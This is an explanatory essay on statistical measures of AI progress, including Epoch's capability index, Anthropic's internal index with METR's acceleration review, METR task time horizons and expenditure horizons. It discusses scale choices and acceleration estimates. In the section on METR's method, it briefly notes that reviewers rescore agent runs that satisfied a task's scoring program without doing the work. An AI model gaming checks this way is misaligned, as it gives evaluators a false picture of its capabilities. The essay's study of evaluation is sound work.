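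Turning an ordinary test into a contest can exaggerate small differences in ability. If two pupils sit a hundred maths tests, and one always gets 61 marks while the other always gets 60, the first wins every comparison. The ratio of their strengths is then infinite, even though the first pupil is only slightly better at maths.

Forecasting contests use scores more modestly. Between May and August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

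The fall in the professionals' lead from 20 points to 0.26 is good evidence that the bots caught up, but dividing 20 by 0.26 doesn't show that the bots became 77 times better. If the bots had done slightly better, the gap would have been zero and the multiple infinite. If the points follow Metaculus's usual logarithmic scoring, a 20-point lead means that the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what actually happened, on a geometric average. At 0.26 points, the advantage is about 0.3%. These percentages compare the probabilities that each group assigned and don't measure how many times more skilled one group is.

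### Questions as opponents

A test question can take the place of an opponent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have Elo ratings. A player who solves a puzzle has in effect beaten it, and the gap between the two ratings gives the player's chance of solving it.

Exam designers use item response models to place test-takers and questions on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve as in Elo. A given step in ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

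Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so most versions add a slope for each question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this to AI, with one change. They treated each benchmark as a single item and used its overall score, since results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

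A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a capability of 2.65 in the paper. WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, has difficulty 0 and slope 1, so the formula predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93%. On an invented harder benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, it predicts 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × 0.15)), or 61%. The table also includes GPT-4, from March 2023, and a hypothetical model 0.55 units above GPT-5, which is how much the best models gained in an average year.

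| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |
| A year beyond GPT-5 | 3.20 | 96% | 89% |

The last step multiplies the odds of success by 1.7 on WinoGrande and by 5.2 on the harder benchmark. Because the slopes differ, the same step in capability multiplies the odds by a different factor on each benchmark, whereas a given step in Elo always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

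Ho and colleagues used the formula to infer capabilities from scores. A model that scores 75% on the invented benchmark must have a capability of about 2.87. Its scores on other benchmarks will imply slightly different values, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty on large values. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

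The index uses this method partly because the data has gaps. A weak model and a very weak one both score zero on a hard benchmark, and two strong models both get nearly everything right on an easy one. The index links benchmarks through the models they share, so it can compare systems released years apart that were never run on the same benchmark. Errors in the links also affect the comparison. For instance, Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

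### A chosen zero, unit and curve

The scores can't determine a zero or a unit for capability. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

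The same GPT-5 model scores about 2.7 on the index's original scale and 150 on its public scale. Its score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the original scale but 1.19 times on the public one, and neither ratio measures how much better GPT-5 is.

Differences between scores are more useful than ratios. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring them in jumps between familiar models. For example, o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They also extrapolated the trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, three times as far above the best models of 2025 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4.5. This is a definite prediction about the index, but it doesn't specify which jobs a model at 4.4 could do, so a forecaster who needs a threshold has to find it elsewhere. Ho and colleagues also tried converting the index into time horizons, which come from the same kind of statistical model.

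Comparing differences requires a scale with equal steps, and the choice of curve determines which steps count as equal. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark with a slope of 1. The usual logistic curve puts them at 0, 2.20 and 4.60, so the second year's gain is 9% larger than the first. The cumulative normal curve, which looks much the same in the middle, puts them at 0, 1.28 and 2.33, so the second gain is 18% smaller. The three scores can't determine which curve is right, so they can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

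The problem is less severe for models with mid-range scores on several benchmarks, where plausible curves are nearly the same. It gets worse as scores approach 100%. With a slope of 1, going from 97% to 98% raises estimated capability about ten times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Errors in a few answer keys can then noticeably shift a model's place on the index.

A single number also obscures what each model is particularly good or bad at. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well a model handles images, several Claude models scored below what their overall scores predicted and Gemini models scored above. The index averages over these differences, and the weight it gives each benchmark depends partly on arbitrary factors. Ho and colleagues point out,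 for example, that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

Still, the single number explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It is good evidence of which of two models generally does better on tests like these, but weaker evidence of how far apart they are.

### The speed-up of 2024

The most important use of the index is to detect whether AI progress has changed pace. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one bend to the scores of the best models at each date, and the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI reports nearly the same speed-up for the public index, from about 8 points a year to about 15.5.

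The "2x" in such reports is a ratio of slopes. Moving the scale's zero leaves both slopes unchanged, and changing its unit multiplies them equally, so neither affects the ratio. This makes it far sounder than a ratio of scores, but it is meaningful only if a one-point gain is the same amount of progress at 120 as at 150. Even then, it doesn't mean that models became twice as good or researchers twice as productive.

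Doubling the slope halves the forecast time for a given gain. A further 20-point gain, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take two and a half years at the old pace and just under 16 months at the new one.

Ho and colleagues tested how easily such a bend could appear by chance by simulating data in which they knew the true pace. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, if one history in four contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, more than half of its alarms would still be false. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. Their own result for 2024 fell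 just short of the twofold change they were testing for.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well they predicted the next six months.

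Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its rate. The choice of curve matters a lot for a forecast, because a straight line keeps the same slope while some of the other curves keep getting steeper.

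WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration with confidence.

### Did the ruler change?

The change in pace could partly reflect a change in the tests. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, the month the pace changed, and many of them test coding, mathematics or multi-step tasks. If scores on newer benchmarks rise faster for the same gain in capability, steady improvement can look like acceleration.

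The slope in the formula should correct for this, but only if it is estimated correctly. Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 4.5 but the fit sets it at 3, perhaps because few models have been tested on it or because the penalty on large values pulls the estimate down. A model that starts at 50% and gains 0.4 units of capability will rise to 86%. With the fitted slope, the same rise implies a gain of 0.6, so progress appears 1.5 times as fast as it was.

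The mix of skills an index tests can cause a similar illusion. Companies trained reasoning models on problems with answers that a computer can check, and around the same time benchmark designers produced more tests of that kind. The index then shifted towards what the new models did best. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

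Epoch replies that other series also accelerated. It found that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the bend in the ECI. This agreement is some evidence of a real acceleration, but the series are not independent. The time horizon and the mathematics index also come from item response models, and both join older, easier tasks to newer, harder ones. WeirdML avoids that particular problem because it is a single benchmark, and it is the only one of these series without a bend. The lack of a bend is equally consistent with the objection and with Epoch's explanation about training.

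If companies release models more often, a chart of record-breaking releases can appear to speed up just because it has more points. Epoch ruled this out by preparing the data in four ways, including one that spreads progress evenly over the days between releases, and reaching the same broad conclusions each time. A real speed-up in mathematics and coding in 2024 seems likely, but the factor of two is much less certain, and there's little basis for extending it to every kind of work.

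### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic maintains a separate version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores link the internal tests to Epoch's public data, so points on the two indices aren't equivalent. To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after that model by the slope before it.

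That ratio was already high in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with the trend split at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Epoch's index differed over the same period. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics.

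A single outstanding model can produce a high ratio without a lasting change in the pace of progress. Suppose one model scores 6 points above a trend of 15.5 points a year, and later models improve from that level at the old rate. They then reach any given score a little under five months earlier than the old trend predicted. If the rate has instead doubled, each further gain takes half as long as before. Only results from later models can distinguish the two cases.

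More models followed, some of them unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in his view, made that reading untenable.

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR found that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including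 all developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

The table applies these ratios to a threshold that Anthropic would have reached in two years at its earlier pace.

| Estimate | Ratio of slopes | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest analysis choice | 1.1 | 22 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
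| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 13 |
| Highest analysis choice | 2.9 | 8 |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3. The judgement is based partly on evidence outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

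The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace, of which AI would account for about 0.7 and other factors for the rest. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found no decisive evidence for AI's role, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

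The tests may again explain some of the change. One objection in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower, all-developer figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the index relies on the flat top of the curve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

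This uncertainty matters in practice because companies can use the slope of an index as a safety trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The blogger nostalgebraist has pointed out that each lab's record shows one break, at different times. The 2024 break is in the best scores across the industry, and the 2025 break is in Anthropic's scores. If each company speeds up once, when it adopts a new way of training, then multiplying the 1.95 from 2024 by the 1.9 from 2025 to conclude that progress is now 3.7 times as fast as in 2023 counts the same kind of event twice. The lower figure for all developers' models is to be expected if part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. However, one break per company so far doesn't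 rule out another, and if AI is now driving most of the change, as METR guesses, the number of past breaks is a poor guide.

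## Task time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success, measured by the time a human expert needs. Unlike a capability index, this measure has a true zero because its unit is time. A forecaster can therefore properly say that one model's horizon is ten times another's, though it is less clear that the first model is ten times better at anything.

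### From stopwatch to horizon

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically gets about four of these attempts.

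METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. If three people succeed after one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, although the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

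An AI agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers look for runs that satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the same S-shape that underlies Elo ratings. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, then

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*).

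When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor, set by the slope β. The table shows an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, whose odds halve with each doubling.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
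| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, but it takes them from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its slope. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks that it usually fails, as METR (2026) pointed out in a January note. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can drop below 80% at a shorter task length. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

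### What an hour on this scale means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are human working time, not the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of an AI could divide them up. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the previous ones.

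An eight-hour horizon also does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR's experts start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would, so someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Unlike most jobs, the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The gap may be large even within AI research, since Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data.

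The 50% success rate could come from an agent that always completes half of the tasks or from one that completes each task half the time. Actual results fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

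Changing the tasks or the people changes the horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and treats the horizons as summaries of performance on that benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model. It also tries a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. This curve and METR's rank the models in much the same way and give horizons of the same order of magnitude, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact horizon in minutes.

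### A trend with several speeds

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not adopt an S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

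METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling times below are METR's. The last two columns convert them into other units.

| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 21 months |
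| First suite, from 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 18 months |
| First suite, from 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Version 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 14 months |
| Version 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

The estimated time for a tenfold increase in the time horizon ranges from 10 to 21 months, depending on the task suite and the starting year of the trend. Starting later gives more weight to recent progress but leaves fewer models to fit the trend to.

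The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time for the period from 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, and METR describes progress as 20% faster. The same change raises the number of doublings per year by 26% and the annual growth factor by nearly 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9.

The doubling time got shorter because METR changed the tasks, not because the models changed. On the new suite, METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall. The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR calculated that interval as if it were drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs,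 so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

### Running out of long tasks

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. These are METR's January figures, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
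| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, which covered 37% of the predicted gain in hours, or 56% in doublings. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.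 The low end of its uncertainty interval is barely above Opus 4.5's horizon, and the high end is far beyond what she had expected for December.

The intervals widen because the suite has few tasks that the best models fail. Estimating where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires both failures and successes near that point, so when failures are scarce, the estimate depends on a handful of results. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Small choices in the analysis then matter too. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one error in its curve fitting had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian describe that measurement as the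 last point on the chart in its original form.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's evaluations with more open-ended tasks and tasks they estimate would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months, which matches version 1.1's trend since 2023 rather than the original release's seven months.

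Results on the open-ended tasks were different. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are ordinal, so they show improvement but have no doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

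### Are equal multiples equal steps?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Whether they represent equal progress depends on how much harder a task becomes for an AI when it takes a person ten times as long.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the original paper, gives a reason to expect longer tasks to be harder for AI agents, which often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the fixed relationship with a spline, a smooth curve whose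 shape comes from the data. It could bend anywhere, as long as longer tasks never became easier.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. An AI that completes half of the 4-minute tasks will also complete nearly half of the 15-minute ones, so a slight improvement raises its horizon from 4 minutes to more than 15. From 30 minutes to 5 hours, difficulty rises with length again, and each doubling of the horizon takes a larger improvement.

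The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds 1 unit of difficulty above 30 minutes but only 0.1 between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes requires 0.33 units of ability and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3. If ability grows by 2 units a year, the first step takes two months and the second takes twenty. A forecaster who measured the doubling time during the first step would predict a date for the second that is far too early.

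Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flat stretch was an accident of fitting by dividing the tasks into five groups by family, fitting their models on four groups and predicting the results on the fifth. Both models scored better than a model with METR's assumption on all twelve measures of accuracy. The gain came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. The difference could be chance for most individual AIs, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. So the result mainly changes the earlier estimates in the trend and hardly affects the latest ones.

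They also found that METR's chart may measure ability better than it measures time. Their model gives each AI an ability score, as an item response model does for exam takers. After a change of zero and unit, these scores match the logarithm of METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. The horizons from the improved model match METR's less closely. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its horizons track ability across the whole suite. On this reading, the chart positions the AIs sensibly relative to one another, but the times on its axis are partly wrong.

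The more serious problem for forecasts is that the longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate up to a week or a month of work. If difficulty levelled off, horizons would jump with little gain in ability, and if it rose faster, they would stall while models kept improving. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation for video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

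### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats each task's human time as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons moved much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

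Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the trend line moves up without changing its slope. The forecast date for a given horizon would still move about five months earlier, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and each doubling has taken about four months since 2023.

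It is unclear whether METR's task times are too short or too long. METR leaves out failed attempts, which excludes the people who would have needed longest and makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR expects its times to be too long compared with the times of professionals who already know the project. These biases concern different people, so they may not offset each other for any particular use of the horizon.

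An error that grows with task length would be worse, since it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger experts worked on the harder tasks. Suppose METR's times are right for 4-minute tasks, but ordinary experts would need 16 hours for the tasks it counts as 8 hours. The increase in length between those tasks would then be 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

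### Minutes or doublings

METR's later estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, one version update would have added more than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, the update looks more ordinary. It added 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

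The example depends on a noisy estimate. At the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, the gain would be only about 25 minutes. Measured by METR's 80% horizons, the update was about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is less absurd but still hard to accept.

One explanation for the exponential growth in time horizons is that the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An experienced programmer might fix a fault in ten minutes that takes a newcomer all day, but few people would call her fifty times as good. Psychologists who study test-taking often model the logarithm of the time a person takes on a question as the question's difficulty minus the person's ability. If METR's tasks work the same way, steady improvement in an AI makes its horizon double at regular intervals, and the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of how much the AI has improved.

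METR's scores fit this account. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks completed, so the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is roughly eight points. METR calculates the horizon from the same successes and failures as the score, so this is not independent proof, but it shows that "the horizon more than doubled" and "the score rose by eight points" can describe the same results.

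The logistic curve allows both readings. For the invented agent in the first table, the odds of success equal the horizon *h* divided by the task length *t*, so doubling the horizon doubles the odds on every task. The horizon then behaves like strength in chess, and its logarithm like an Elo rating. The odds double only because this agent's odds halve each time the task length doubles. With a gentler slope, doubling the horizon might raise the odds by 50%.

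One argument for comparing time horizons in minutes rather than logarithms is that employers pay for labour by the hour. At $150 an hour, a 5-hour task costs $750 and a 12-hour task $1,800, so an agent that can take over the longer one saves more than twice as much each time. But total savings depend on how many tasks of each length a company has, which a horizon does not measure. If a company has a thousand one-hour tasks a month and a single 12-hour one, raising an agent's horizon from 5 to 12 hours makes little difference to the savings. The value also depends on the cost of checking the work and repairing failures, which at 50% success could easily exceed the wages saved.

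The choice between minutes and doublings does not change the date at which a trend reaches a given level, just as with odds and log-odds. It does affect descriptions of the pace of progress, because a trend that accelerates rapidly in minutes can be steady when measured in doublings.

### Counting money instead of hours

A time horizon doesn't measure the cost of the agent's work. It is also based on pass-or-fail scores, so nearly succeeding counts the same as achieving nothing. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. It is the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so the horizon is the point where hiring people becomes cheaper.

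METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Two prolific contributors gave answers implying that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then started six agents from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000.

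Suppose an agent speeds up the training by 1.2% with its first $1,000 and then finds nothing more. People would need 1.2 × $2,500, or $3,000, for the same improvement. They would do better with any larger budget, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, even if it goes on to spend $10,000. Running the agent again does not double the gain. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches and soon runs out of fruit, even after returning to the tree many times.

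The measure has a true zero, but some of its ratios are useless. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeated measurements showed that their gains were only random variation in training times. Their horizons are therefore zero, so the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which made real improvements, are infinitely many times better. The dollar figures also depend on the estimate of what an improvement costs in human labour. If a 1% improvement really costs $5,000, the horizon of the agent in the example doubles to $6,000 without any change in the agent. METR expects such an error to distort the ratios between models less than the dollar amounts.

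METR suggests the "cost saving" as an alternative. A sensible manager would stop paying the agent once another dollar would buy more progress from people. If the agent has reached 0.8% for $500 by then, and people would have needed $2,000 to get there, it has saved $1,500. This is closer to what the agent is worth, but METR finds it harder to estimate. On either measure, the sums were small compared with what people had already put into the contest. Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the dollars are hard to convert back into hours of labour.

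METR now uses the contest in its assessments of new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a budget version of the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but did not say how many times better it was.

An expenditure horizon exists only while people overtake the agent at some budget. METR notes that if agents did better than people at every budget throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would already count the research as automated. Researchers would then have to compare agents by another measure, such as the dollars each needs for a 1% improvement.

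## Reading high reliability off a time horizon

An agent working at its 50% time horizon fails half the time, which is far too often for work that nobody checks. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. To succeed 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, an agent may need a 50% horizon anywhere from about 70 to more than 1,000 times that length, depending on which plausible curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer.

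### A constant risk per minute

The simplest curve comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which takes it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance that something that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, so one that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. Ord suggested that AI agents fail in much the same way, with a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person.

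The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀). The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from

*T*ₚ ÷ *T*₅₀ = ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5).

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5, or 1/69, of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

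Ord's main evidence was that this curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. It fitted better for some agents and worse for others. He also checked the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's figure of 15. But METR read that figure off its own fitted curve, so the comparison is partly between two curves.

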